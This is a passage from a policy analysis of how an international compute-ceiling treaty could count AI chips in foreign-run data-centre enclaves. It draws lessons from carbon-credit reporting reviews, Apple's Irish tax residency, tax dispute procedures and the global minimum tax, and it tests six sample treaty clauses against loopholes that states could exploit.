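A team of experts reviews the initial and two-yearly reports for completeness, transparency, and consistency with the partner state's reports. It can recommend corrections but cannot impose a penalty or judge whether a state's climate target is ambitious enough.

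### What the first reviews found

Eleven experts carried out the first reviews in October 2024, and the secretariat published five of them in May 2025. These five covered Switzerland and its partners Ghana, Thailand and Vanuatu, as well as Guyana, which sells forest credits. UNFCCC's *Art. 6.2 Information Session* (2025) reports that the experts found inconsistencies in all five countries' reports. Common problems included how states authorised and tracked credits and how they planned to make the adjustments.

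"Inconsistency" here usually meant that a state had not explained something fully enough, not that a seller and buyer had reported different tonnages. For example, UNFCCC reviewers could not tell from Ghana's report how its registry would assign unique identifiers or ensure that neither side could later deny a transfer between registries. Such gaps in the arrangements for preventing double counting do not prove that it has happened.

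On 29 May, UNFCCC (2026) published a later review of Tunisia's report. The review also found "significant" inconsistencies, according to Carbon Pulse's *UN review points to inconsistencies, transparency gaps in Tunisia’s carbon market plans* (2026). Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) noted that by mid-June, reviewers had found inconsistencies in every report they had examined.

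States are supposed to correct the problems in their next report, but this can take a long time. An updated report from October 2025 was still awaiting review when the UNFCCC listed the status of reports in June 2026. Trading can continue in the meantime. Switzerland completed a purchase of credits from a cookstove project in Ghana in July 2025, and nine months later the UN platform still had no information on the project for reviewers to check, according to Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise?* (2026). Switzerland had, however, published details on its own website.

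Governments disagree about how serious these problems are. At the climate summit in November 2025, some blamed the poor results on the system's early stage, while others saw a structural failure and proposed a programme to improve the reviews. Strong opposition kept the proposal out of the final text. Some critics have made the opposite complaint, that reviewers apply standards from a separate UN-run credit scheme. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6.2 TERs are in their lane, but PACM could add clarity* (2026) reported that a senior UN climate official rejected this.

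There is still little evidence on how often buyers' and sellers' tonnages match. The initial reports describe plans more than transactions, and the first biennial reports, from states such as Zimbabwe, were awaiting review in 2026. The next round is due on 31 December 2026.

### When the books balance but the cut is not real

Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, argues that even perfect adjustments would not make the system sound. A credit represents the difference between actual emissions and a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Nobody can observe the baseline, and both the seller and the buyer gain if it is too high.

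Guyana is the group's main example. Its method raises the baseline for countries with a lot of forest and little deforestation, so Guyana can earn credits while its emissions rise. Carbon Market Watch attributes 28.2 million of Guyana's credits for 2016 to 2020 to overestimation. That is a critic's figure, but the UN reviewers also found that the upward adjustment did not produce a conservative baseline. Vanuatu told its reviewers that its method did not require a baseline below business as usual, and that it would replace the method by the end of 2025. The reviewers recommended that Vanuatu switch as soon as possible.

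The worked example shows why the adjustment doesn't reveal the problem. If the seller would have emitted 9,850,000 tonnes without the electric buses, rather than 10,000,000, the project has cut only 50,000 tonnes. The seller still sells credits for 200,000 tonnes, and every figure in the table stays the same.

Defenders of the system can reply that the seller has to make up for its own exaggeration. It must add back 200,000 tonnes, so it has to cut another 100,000 elsewhere to meet its target of 9,900,000. The two states' emissions then total 14,700,000, the sum of their targets. The adjustment gives the seller's government a reason to refuse inflated credits.

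This works only if the seller's target is demanding. With a target of 10,500,000 tonnes, the seller could add back the 200,000 tonnes and still be below it. The two states would then emit 14,800,000 tonnes, compared with 14,650,000 if the seller had skipped the project and the buyer had met its target at home. A vague target has a similar effect, because nobody can tell whether the added tonnes cause the seller to miss it. States set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, so the reply is weakest for sellers with the least ambitious targets.

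### What carries over to a stock of chips

Counting chips avoids the baseline problem, because an inspector can count the H100s in a building without estimating how many would have been there otherwise. The problem would arise only if a treaty rewarded states for chips they had decided not to buy.

Compute ceilings can be too loose, just as emissions targets can. If the host state in the compute example had a ceiling of 400,000 H100-equivalents instead of 150,000, it would comply whether or not the enclave's 100,000 counted toward its total. A paired adjustment could move those chips from one state's balance to the other's without changing the territorial count, but it wouldn't restrain either state unless the ceilings were tight.

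Emissions also differ from chips in how long they count. A tonne that a state sells for 2025 affects only the 2025 accounts, while a chip counts at every reporting date until somebody moves or scraps it. An adjustment for an enclave would therefore have to continue from year to year, and change when the operator added chips or sold the site. If the treaty checked ceilings on only one day a year, two states could agree to shift the enclave between their balances just before that day.

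The reason for rejecting a territorial rule for ships hardly applies to data centres, almost all of which stand on some state's land. The history of ship fuel is more useful as a warning about temporary solutions, because the fuel's separate entry in greenhouse gas accounts has lasted three decades. Negotiators who could not agree on enclaves might also list them separately and promise to allocate them later. The chips would at least be visible, but no ceiling would apply to them, and states that benefited from the exemption would have little reason to end it.

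## International tax: companies resident nowhere and procedures for settling disputes

Fuel for international shipping appears in no state's emissions total because governments never agreed which state should count it. A company can likewise be tax resident in no state, even when the governments concerned have clear rules. Apple's Irish subsidiaries are the best-known case.

### Apple's Irish subsidiaries

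Many states tax their resident companies on worldwide profits, but tax non-resident companies only on what they earn locally. In May 2013, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations announced in *Subcommittee to Examine Offshore Profit Shifting and Tax Avoidance by Apple Inc* that Apple claimed three of its foreign subsidiaries were not tax resident in any nation.

Apple had incorporated all three companies in Ireland but managed them from California. US law based tax residence on where a company was incorporated, so the United States treated them as foreign. Ireland also treated them as foreign, because Irish law based the residence of companies of this kind on where they were managed. If Apple had incorporated them in the United States and managed them from Ireland, both countries would have treated them as tax residents.

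| | Managed in the United States | Managed in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporated in the United States | Resident in the United States | Resident in both |
| Incorporated in Ireland | Resident in neither | Resident in Ireland |

One of the three, Apple Operations International, owned most of Apple's other foreign companies and had no employees. Between 2006 and 2012, it held 32 of its 33 board meetings in California. The Senate investigators found that it received about $30 billion from 2009 to 2012 and had filed no corporate income tax return anywhere for five years. Apple Sales International, which resold Apple's products outside the Americas, earned $22 billion before tax in 2011 and paid about $10 million in tax, a rate of 0.05 percent. Apple told the senators that it paid all the taxes it owed.

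The United States and Ireland each applied their own rule correctly, as the two states do in the worked example when neither counts the enclave. If both had used the same residence rule, either the US or the Irish one, it would have covered Apple's subsidiaries.

In 2013 Ireland barred companies incorporated there from being resident nowhere, with effect from 2015 for existing companies. A year later it made incorporation in Ireland sufficient for residence unless a tax treaty assigned the company to another state, and gave existing companies until the end of 2020 to adapt. Documents leaked to journalists in 2017 showed that Apple had arranged for two of the subsidiaries to be managed from Jersey, which charges most companies no income tax. The subsidiaries then had a state of residence but still owed little tax there. A compute treaty could have the same problem if operators were free to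 have their clusters counted in the total of whichever state had the most room under its ceiling.

### The European Union's case against Ireland

The European Commission challenged Apple's Irish tax bills on different grounds. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The European Commission prevails in its Apple State aid action against Ireland* explains that Apple Sales International and its parent company, Apple Operations Europe, were not resident in Ireland but had branches that were taxable there. Two Irish tax rulings had approved the method for calculating the branches' share of the profit. By the Commission's figures, Apple Sales International made a profit of about €16 billion in 2011, and Ireland taxed about €50 million of it. The rest was assigned on paper to a head office that had no staff or premises and was not located in any country.

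The Commission decided in 2016 that this method gave Apple an illegal subsidy. Apple and Ireland appealed and won in 2020, but the EU Court of Justice set that ruling aside on 10 September 2024. Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024) notes that the final judgment upheld the Commission's findings on how Apple had allocated its profits. Ireland had to collect €13.1 billion in tax and just over €1 billion in interest, according to eolas Magazine's *Apple must pay €14.1 billion to Ireland in ‘final judgement’ decision*.

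So the judgment assigned most of the companies' profit to their Irish branches, where Ireland already had a right to tax it, and did not make the companies resident in Ireland. The equivalent for an enclave cluster would be a finding that the host state had used the right rule but left out chips that the rule covered.

Ireland spent eight years arguing that Apple did not owe it the money, probably because it valued its reputation among foreign investors more than a single payment. Neither Apple nor the two governments had a reason to complain that the profits were untaxed, so a Senate investigation and an EU institution had to raise the matter. A compute treaty would also need to give someone else the right to raise a case if two states both gained from leaving an enclave out of their totals.

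### When two states claim the same company

The opposite error is double taxation. If a company with a profit of $100 million were resident in both the United States and Ireland, it could owe 21 percent in American tax and 12.5 percent in Irish tax, or $33.5 million in all, unless one of the countries gave relief.

Most tax treaties follow a model text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. When two countries both count a person as a resident, the model applies these tests in order: permanent home, closest personal and economic ties, usual place of living and nationality. If none of them settles the question, the two tax authorities have to agree on an answer.

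Under the single test that used to apply, a company that both states claimed was resident only where its "place of effective management" was. This gave an answer without negotiation, but countries interpreted the phrase differently, and a company could influence the result by choosing where its directors met. Board meetings are easy to move, as the record of Apple Operations International suggests.

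In 2017 the OECD replaced the test with case-by-case agreement between the two countries' tax authorities. The authorities now consider where the company is managed, where it is incorporated and any other relevant facts. Until they agree, the company gets no relief under the treaty except what they both allow. That removes most of the benefit of staging a board meeting, but a company may have to wait years to learn where it is resident. Many governments declined to adopt the change when the OECD offered a quick way to write it into their existing treaties.

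Drafters of an operator rule for chips would face the same choice. If the treaty assigned clusters to the state of the operator's head office, operators could move their head offices on paper. If it left each case to negotiation, states would not know whether they were under their ceilings until the talks ended. A territorial rule largely avoids the problem because a data centre is much harder to move than the place where a company's board meets.

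Either kind of tie-breaker also works only when both states claim the company as a tax resident. It would not have applied to Apple's subsidiaries, which neither state claimed.

### How two tax authorities settle a case

Most double taxation disputes concern profits rather than residence. Suppose a company in state A sells phones to its subsidiary in state B for $100 million. Auditors in B decide that an independent buyer would have paid only $90 million, so they add $10 million to the subsidiary's profit. State A has already taxed that $10 million as the parent company's profit.

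The company can then ask for a mutual agreement procedure, in which the two tax authorities negotiate directly. According to the OECD's *Manual on Effective Mutual Agreement Procedures (2026 Edition)* (2026), the authority that receives the request first checks that the request is eligible and that the objection seems justified. If the authority can fix the problem alone, for instance by cancelling its own auditors' adjustment, it should do so. Otherwise it has to open talks with the other state.

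| Stage | What happens | Time limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The company presents its case | Within three years of first notice of the disputed tax |
| First position paper | Usually comes from the state that made the adjustment | Six to eight months after a complete request |
| Reply | The other state agrees or proposes an alternative | Ten to twelve months after a complete request |
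| Agreement | The authorities settle the case | 24 months from the official start date |
| Consent | The company accepts and drops its lawsuits | One to two months after notification |
| Implementation | The states issue refunds or new bills | Usually three months after consent |

Only the three-year limit comes from the model treaty, and the rest are targets in non-binding guidance. In the phone example, the authorities might agree on a price of $94 million. State B would then tax an extra $6 million, state A would give up its claim to tax that $6 million, and all the profit would be taxed once.

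The OECD recommends that the auditors who made the adjustment stay out of the talks, except to clarify facts. A settlement can be a compromise between two methods of calculation, and it sets no precedent. This makes settlements easier to reach, but similar cases can end differently. In a compute treaty, other members would want to know why one 100,000-chip enclave counted toward the host state and the next toward the home state.

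A company has to give up its lawsuits before a settlement takes effect, partly because a later court ruling could leave its profits untaxed. In one of the manual's examples, the authorities agree that a company from state A has a taxable branch in state B, so B taxes the branch's profits and A gives relief. A court in B later rules that there was never a branch. B refunds the tax, but A may be unable to withdraw its relief, in which case neither state taxes the profits.

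Domestic deadlines can also prevent a refund. The model treaty has a clause that overrides them, but almost 20 percent of the treaties covered by the OECD's peer reviews contain neither that clause nor the accepted alternative.

### How long cases take

OECD (2025), using data from 141 jurisdictions, reported that the cases closed in 2024 had taken 27.4 months on average. Transfer pricing cases, which are disputes over prices within a company group, took 30.9 months, and other cases took 24.5. The authorities fully resolved 76 percent of cases and closed 4 percent without agreement. Most of the rest ended in partial relief or relief under domestic law, or because the request was withdrawn or rejected.

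Companies opened 1,265 transfer pricing cases that year and the authorities closed 1,119, according to BDO's *OECD*. The number of open cases rose by 3.9 percent, so the backlog must have been around 3,900 at the end of the year. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Sees Boom in New Tax Dispute Resolution Cases Worldwide* (2025) put the rise in new transfer pricing cases at 29 percent. Orbitax's *OECD Tax News* reported faster resolution and a record number of closed cases in 2025.

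The rate of agreement is probably high partly because money is easy to divide, the same officials meet again over other cases, and few single cases matter much to a national budget. A dispute over an enclave that puts a state over its ceiling would be more political.

Companies can also ask two tax authorities to agree in advance on how to divide future profits. The OECD found that these agreements took an average of 39.6 months in 2024, and that the share of applications rejected or closed without agreement rose from 12 to more than 19 percent.

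### Binding arbitration

Tax authorities must try to agree, but they are not required to reach an agreement. Some tax treaties therefore add arbitration, which can impose an answer, unlike the consultative group under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Tax arbitration settles disputes between two states, whereas arbitration under nuclear safeguards is between one state and the inspectorate.

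Under the model treaty, the company can request arbitration in writing if the case is still open two years after both authorities received the information they needed. Some states prefer three years. The authority that receives the request should notify the other within ten days. The two should then agree, ideally within 60 days, on a short description of the case that they can use to check potential arbitrators for conflicts of interest. Usually each state appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third.

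The arbitrators deal only with the issues that remain open. Under the OECD's multilateral tax convention, they normally must choose one of the two states' proposals without changing it. If state A proposes that B tax $3 million of the disputed $10 million and B proposes $7 million, they cannot pick $5 million. An extreme proposal is likely to lose, so each state has a reason to make a moderate one.

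The authorities then carry out the decision through a mutual agreement. The company can reject it and go to court instead, and under some treaties the two states can replace it by agreeing on a different solution. Most treaties rule out arbitration if a court in either state has already decided the issue.

Few cases reach an arbitration panel. Officials told the OECD that they work much harder on a case once it reaches about 18 months, and that some deadlocked cases had settled just before the deadline. This is the officials' own account, and those cases might have settled anyway, but it suggests that a compute treaty could benefit from an arbitration clause even if states hardly ever used it.

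The arbitration clause has to be hard to block. One tax authority reported that its treaty partner refused arbitration because the two had not agreed on procedural rules, and also refused to agree on any. A treaty can prevent this by including default rules. Other governments reject arbitration altogether because they do not want outsiders deciding how much tax they may collect. They would probably be at least as reluctant to let outsiders decide how many AI chips they may have.

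### What happens while a case is open

If both states have collected tax on the same $10 million, the company bears the double tax until they settle. Governments can suspend collection during the procedure, which the 2026 manual also covers, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Manual on Effective Mutual Agreement Procedures 2026*, but practice varies. Interest can add to the company's cost, since one state may charge interest on unpaid tax while the other pays none on its refund. The OECD recommends that when states reduce the tax, they at least reduce interest and related penalties in proportion.

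Apple's disputed tax went into an escrow account in Dublin, which held almost €13.8 billion at the end of 2023, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court ruling paves way for Apple to pay Ireland* (2024). Neither Apple nor Ireland could spend it during the appeals.

The closest equivalent for an enclave would be switching the chips off under seal until the case ended. If the case lasted as long as the average tax case, the operator would lose more than two years of the chips' useful life. If the chips kept running, the delay could matter more than it does in tax, because a government can refund money with interest but cannot undo a training run. In 27.4 months, 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak 16-bit speed could complete more than 3,500 training runs of 10²⁴ operations, the size that MIRI's draft treaty would ban. Ceilings would therefore need a provisional rule for counting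 disputed chips from the first day.

### The order of claims in the global minimum tax

The global minimum tax, which more than 135 countries and territories endorsed in 2021, gives several states, in a fixed order, a right to tax unclaimed profits. It aims to make multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay 15 percent in every country where they operate.

Suppose a group makes $100 million in a host state that taxes it at 5 percent. Leaving aside a deduction for local wages and equipment, the missing tax is:

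top-up tax = (15% − 5%) × $100 million = $10 million

The host state has the first claim and can collect the $10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the state of the group's parent company can collect it. If neither does, the other states where the group operates can divide the amount, half in proportion to the group's employees in each state and half in proportion to its tangible assets there. If state X had 60 percent of those employees and 20 percent of those assets, and state Y had the rest, X would get 40 percent, or $4 million, and Y would get $6 million.

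The rules also assign a company that is resident nowhere to the country where it was created, which would have put Apple's three subsidiaries in Ireland. If two states claim a company, the tax treaty between them determines where it is resident. If the treaty requires the tax authorities to agree and they have not, the company is assigned to the state where it paid more tax that year. The minimum tax can therefore be applied while the authorities are still arguing about residence for other purposes.

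No state has to adopt these taxes. The system relies on self-interest, because a host state that leaves the $10 million uncollected is probably letting another government collect it, without making itself any more attractive to the company. A compute ceiling reverses that incentive, since a state that counts an enclave uses up part of its own allowance. A fallback claimant for AI clusters would therefore need a duty, not just a right, to count the chips.

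### The exemption for US groups

The United States signed up to the 2021 plan but never adopted its rules. It has minimum taxes of its own, and it objected that other countries could collect top-up tax on US groups, even on profits those groups made in the United States. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors and companies from countries that taxed US groups this way. It dropped the idea after the other G7 members agreed in June to support an exemption for US groups.

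The countries behind the minimum tax adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026 as part of a "side-by-side" arrangement. It applies to financial years that begin in 2026 or later. It covers groups whose parent company is in any state with sufficiently strong minimum taxes on both domestic and foreign profits, but the United States was the only state listed as qualifying when the arrangement was published.

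Only the host state's claim survived:

| Who has adopted the rules | Top-up tax from most groups | Top-up tax from a US group since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The host state | $10 million to the host | $10 million to the host |
| The parent's state, but not the host | $10 million to the parent's state | None |
| Only states X and Y | $4 million to X, $6 million to Y | None |

The US government may still tax the profits under its own minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax is based mainly on the average rate a group pays abroad, while tax under the global rules is calculated separately for each country. A group with another $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 25 percent would pay an average of 15 percent abroad. It would owe $10 million for the low-tax country under the global rules, but generally nothing under the US minimum tax.

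Supporters can argue that US groups already face comparable taxes and that the alternative was a trade conflict that might have ended the scheme. Groups from other countries can reply that they now face stricter rules than their US competitors. Both arguments would come up again in talks on a compute treaty, where the United States would have even more bargaining power because its companies own most of the world's AI chips. It might ask that its own export licensing and company reports replace the treaty's count of US-run clusters abroad.

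The tax arrangement suggests that a host state's claim is the most likely to survive such a demand. Saudi Arabia could count the chips in a US-run data centre in Riyadh without US help, provided it could get the numbers, whereas France would have little chance of enforcing a claim to those chips over US objections. The tax exemption has stated conditions, a public list of states that meet them and a review due by 2029, so other governments can at least see what they gave up and ask for it back.

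## Treaty clauses tested on one cluster, and how states could exploit them

Under a compute ceiling, a state that counts an enclave cluster has less room for other chips. In the worked example, leaving out the enclave frees room for 100,000 H100-equivalents in either state's total. The host state, for instance, could add 50,000 chips instead of having to remove 50,000. Unless the treaty specifies which state must declare the enclave, each has a reason to leave it to the other.

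### What each state gains

The table models this as a game between the two states, with invented numbers. One point is the value of room for 100,000 chips. The states break the treaty only if neither declares the enclave. If inspectors then find it, each state loses three points for the lost room and a penalty.

| | Home state declares the enclave | Home state leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Host state declares it | Host 0, home 0 | Host 0, home 1 |
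| Host state leaves it out | Host 1, home 0 | 0.4 each if the chance of detection is 20%; −0.5 each if it is 50% |

The figures in the last cell are averages:

payoff = 1 − 3 × chance of detection

If the chance of detection is below one in three, each state does better by leaving the enclave out of its declaration, whatever the other does. Above that level, both lose if neither declares it, but each would still prefer that the other did. If the chance is 50 percent and the states cannot coordinate, in one equilibrium each omits the enclave two times in three, so neither declares it in 44 percent of cases. Better inspections therefore can't replace an attribution rule. If the treaty makes the host state alone responsible, the host can no longer hope that the home state will declare the enclave instead, and at a 50 percent chance of detection it does better by declaring.

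Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar threshold in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. In the main example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected secret advance 3.2 and a detected one 1.0. Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection reaches:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent

A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the target for nuclear safeguards at about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion. With Gan's numbers, reaching 90 percent would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than three times as much as either country would be willing to pay for. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 32 percent detection probability is not a target for a real treaty.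 But in the formula, a heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection.

In Gan's model, each country loses when the other cheats, so each wants to catch the other. But the host state and the home state both gain from an undeclared enclave, so a third state or the treaty's secretariat would have to raise the matter.

The incentives reverse if a higher count brings a benefit. Suppose the treaty requires each state to cut its compute by 20 percent from a baseline. The two states together may keep 960,000 H100-equivalents if the enclave is in one baseline, and 1,040,000 if it is in both. Claiming the enclave twice would also help them, at the other members' expense, if the treaty allotted new chips or votes in proportion to declared compute. However, double claims are easier to catch than omissions.

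A state would gain the most by claiming the enclave for the baseline and disclaiming it once the ceilings apply. A treaty can prevent this by using one attribution rule for both. Baselines could also encourage states to buy chips before the treaty starts. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, already expects that states anticipating a ban might stockpile compute to keep some of it unmonitored. Setting the baseline at a date before negotiations began would at least remove the reward for buying chips after that date.

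### Six sample clauses

The six clauses below are illustrative drafts, not the text of any treaty. They all count chips rather than data centres. "Covered chips" means AI chips in clusters above the treaty's size threshold.

The table applies each clause to the worked example, with ceilings of 150,000 for the host state and 1,050,000 for the home state.

| Clause | Host state's count | Home state's count | Result |
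|---|---|---|---|
| Territory only | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Host 50,000 over |
| Operator, with the host as fallback | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | Home 50,000 over |
| Agreed split, half each | 150,000 | 1,050,000 | Both exactly at their ceilings |
| Separate ceilings for territory and operator | 200,000 by territory, 100,000 by operator | 1,000,000 by territory, 1,100,000 by operator | Host 50,000 over by territory, home 50,000 over by operator |
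| Declaration by both, counted toward the host | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Host 50,000 over |
| Paired adjustment after the home state's company sells half the enclave to a host-state company | 150,000 | 1,050,000 | Both exactly at their ceilings |

### Counting by territory or by operator

A territorial clause could be one sentence:

> Each Party shall count toward its ceiling all covered chips on its territory, whoever owns or operates them and whatever law governs the site.

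The phrase about governing law stops a host state from excluding a data embassy. The most likely exploit is to use a host outside the treaty. If the home state's companies moved 200,000 chips from home to a non-member, the home state's count would fall to 800,000 and it could install another 250,000 at home. Its companies would then run 1,350,000 chips, up from 1,100,000, without the home state exceeding its ceiling. Barnett thinks other governments could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, but that enough untracked chips in such states could make tracking infeasible.

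A second sentence would close most of this gap:

> Covered chips that a Party's government or companies operate in a state outside this treaty count toward that Party's ceiling.

The home state's count would then include the 200,000 chips abroad. Each chip located in a member state or run by a member's company would count exactly once. The treaty would still leave out chips that non-members ran in their own territory, and no attribution rule can add those to a member's total.

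An operator clause reverses the order:

> Covered chips count toward the ceiling of the Party whose government operates them, or in which the operator's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If there is no such Party, or if the operator's identity is in doubt, they count toward the host state's ceiling.

The home state could get around this with a shell operator. Its company could transfer the formal contract for the enclave to a firm in another member state that had room for 100,000 more chips under its ceiling, and keep running the machines itself. The chips would still be counted once, but in the other state's total, which would put the home state back under its ceiling. The parent-company test catches a subsidiary but not an independent firm paid to hold the contract.

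The treaty can fix this by defining the operator as whoever controls the cluster in practice. If the home state's company still ran the machines, the chips would stay in the home state's total regardless of the contract.

The fallback gives the home state an incentive to hide the operator's identity, because the enclave passes to the host if nobody can identify the operator. The host could protect itself by refusing a power connection to any operator that did not disclose its ownership. The treaty could also penalise the home state for withholding information. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation and presume from it that the state has also broken the underlying rule.

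### Splitting a cluster between two states

The third clause lets the two governments choose:

> The host state and the operator's home state may divide a cluster between their ceilings. The division takes effect when both have notified the same shares, which must total 100 percent, and lasts three years.

An even split suits this example because it puts both states exactly at their ceilings. If the shares are percentages, later growth is split too, so another 20,000 chips in the enclave would add 10,000 to each state's count and put each over its ceiling.

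Dividing a cluster this way partly merges two ceilings into one. The host and the home state are allowed 1,200,000 chips in total, and they can shift up to 100,000 of these from one state's count to the other's by changing the shares. Other members may not mind, since the total stays the same, but they would if the ceilings were meant to keep one particular state from gaining a lead.

A prolonged dispute over the shares could leave chips uncounted. Suppose each state insists that the other should take 70 percent and declares only 30,000 of the enclave's chips. Neither state declares the other 40,000. The host's total is then 130,000 and the home state's is 1,030,000. Both are under their ceilings, so neither has any reason to give way. The requirement that the shares add up to 100 percent prevents this only if another rule applies until the states agree, such as counting the whole cluster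 toward the host.

### Two ceilings and a check on the totals

A treaty could instead limit what each state hosts and what it operates:

> The covered chips on a Party's territory shall not exceed its territorial ceiling. The covered chips that its government and companies operate, on any territory, shall not exceed its operator ceiling.

The adapted treaty on conventional forces used this structure and put its national and territorial ceilings in separate protocols (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 2001). A compute treaty could copy that layout to discourage anyone from adding the two sets of numbers together.

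If the host's territorial and operator ceilings were both 150,000 chips and the home state's were both 1,050,000, only an enclave of up to 50,000 chips would fit. To permit the existing enclave, negotiators would have to raise the host's territorial ceiling to 200,000 and the home state's operator ceiling to 1,100,000. In return, they could lower the host's operator ceiling to 100,000 and the home state's territorial ceiling to 1,000,000, but then the home state's companies could not bring all their chips home if the host expelled them. The conventional forces treaty avoided this problem by not letting a state's national ceiling exceed its territorial one.

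The US AI Diffusion Rule also set limits on both countries and companies. Companies that qualified to exceed the country caps were still barred from building the very largest data centres in many places (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A similar limit on each site would restrict how much any one enclave could add to the two counts.

Counting chips in two ways also gives the secretariat a simple check:

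| Location | Host state's operators | Home state's operators | Total on territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Home state | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total by operator | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |

The territorial totals and the operator totals each add up to 1,200,000. The two sums must be equal if every host and every operator belongs to a member state, because each chip has one location and one operator. If the home state left the enclave out of its report, the operator totals would add up to only 1,100,000, and the difference of 100,000 would match the size of the missing cluster.

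Non-members break the check. Suppose the home state's companies also run 50,000 chips in a state outside the treaty, and a company from that state runs 20,000 in the host state. The members' territorial totals are now 220,000 and 1,000,000, or 1,220,000 together. Their operator totals are 100,000 and 1,150,000, or 1,250,000. Nobody has made a mistake, but the sums differ by 30,000:

operator total − territorial total = chips members run in non-members − chips non-members run in members

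The secretariat can restore the check by having members report both kinds of chips separately. It would subtract 50,000 from the operator total and 20,000 from the territorial total, leaving 1,200,000 in each. The home state would be the only source for the 50,000, since the non-member would have no duty to confirm it.

The totals can match even when both reports are incomplete. If both states leave out the enclave, each total falls to 1,100,000 and they still match. The same happens if an operator divides its chips into clusters below the treaty's size threshold, because neither count includes those chips.

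Splitting a large cluster this way would be awkward. With a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, hiding 100,000 chips would take 6,250 sites, but hiding 1,000 would take only 63. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the practice to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports, and notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents.

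Scher and colleagues' draft forbids states to break up clusters in order to avoid the threshold, or to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. A ceiling would need a further rule on how to add up what remains:

> All AI chips that one person or company controls on a Party's territory count as one cluster, however many sites hold them.

This works if the 63 sites have one owner, but if each has a different nominal owner, inspectors again have to find out who is in control. For training runs, Barnett suggests also limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the case of some sceptics, who think that controlling AI compute would require controlling all distributed computing. That objection is stronger against a ban on small training runs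 than against a ceiling, which can still work if inspectors miss a few thousand chips.

### Declarations by both states

The fifth clause separates the duty to report a chip from the ceiling it counts toward:

> The host state and the operator's home state shall each declare every covered chip by serial number within 30 days of its installation. Each chip counts once, toward the host state's ceiling.

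If the home state lists only 99,000 of the enclave's 100,000 chips, the secretariat can ask about each of the other 1,000. The home state could get its list from the operator. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records for data centres abroad, because the operators are under their home governments' jurisdiction.

If only the host has a ceiling, the home state loses no room for other chips by reporting the enclave honestly. That is an advantage over two ceilings, under which both states save room by leaving the enclave out. But the home state may still want to hide chips, because the host is 50,000 over its ceiling and, if it has to make cuts, may start with the foreign ones. The two governments could agree to leave the same chips off both lists.

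The most likely exploit is therefore for both states to leave the cluster off their lists, which comparing the lists will not reveal. Satellites may also miss the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tries to conceal them. Barnett adds that governments may not want anyone to track the chips in their military data centres.

An operator's declaration can be checked independently against sales records. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced only about 15 percent to a particular facility. That project looked only for large sites, so a full search would find more. Still, for chips sold before the treaty, underreporting by a company may be easier to notice than underreporting by a country.

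People who work at the site are another source of information. Scher and colleagues' draft protects whistleblowers who report concealed chips or false declarations, and obliges member states to offer them asylum. These protections would matter in an enclave, where staff might otherwise fear both governments.

False serial numbers in a declared cluster are easier to find. If 1 percent of the 100,000 entries are false, inspectors who check 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

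1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

### Sales just before the count

The sixth clause covers a change of operator when the chips stay where they are. It would supplement an operator ceiling:

> When control of covered chips passes from one Party's operator to another's, both Parties shall notify the same serial numbers and date. The chips leave the first Party's total and enter the second's when the notices match.

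If the home state's company sells 50,000 of the enclave's chips to a host-state company, the home state's operator total falls from 1,100,000 to 1,050,000 and the host's rises from 100,000 to 150,000. If the host delays its notice to stay under its ceiling, the chips remain in the home state's total, so the home state has a reason to press the host to file it. A state that exports nuclear material under IAEA safeguards likewise remains responsible for it until the recipient takes over that responsibility.

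A buyer from a state outside the treaty would never file a notice. In that case, the clause should move the chips to the host state's total, as the operator clause's fallback does.

Matching notices do not prevent a sale that lasts only a few days. If the treaty sets the count for 31 December, the home state's company could sell 50,000 chips on 30 December and buy them back on 2 January. Both states would comply on the day of the count, and every notice would be accurate.

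Averaging the count over the year would expose this. The home state would have run 1,050,000 chips for three days and 1,100,000 for the other 362, for an average of about 1,099,600. A minimum holding period of six months would also work, but it could obstruct genuine sales, such as those after an operator's bankruptcy.

Random count dates are a third option. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of visits and can commit in advance to a random schedule. In the model, the other side then acts legally as long as inspections remain. A secretariat that used up its visits by September would lose that effect for the rest of the year, so it should always keep some in reserve. Real inspectors also miss violations, so random dates are less reliable than in the model.

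### How long a dispute can last

Even a clear clause will produce disputes, for instance over who controls a jointly run data centre. The table compares how six regimes handle conflicting declarations or claims.

| Regime | Deadlines | Who decides | What counts in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 5 days to explain; none for a ruling | The United States and China, by consensus | No rule |
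| Conventional forces in Europe | 15 days to open an extra session, which lasts up to four weeks | Nobody can impose an answer | No rule in the protocol on disputes |
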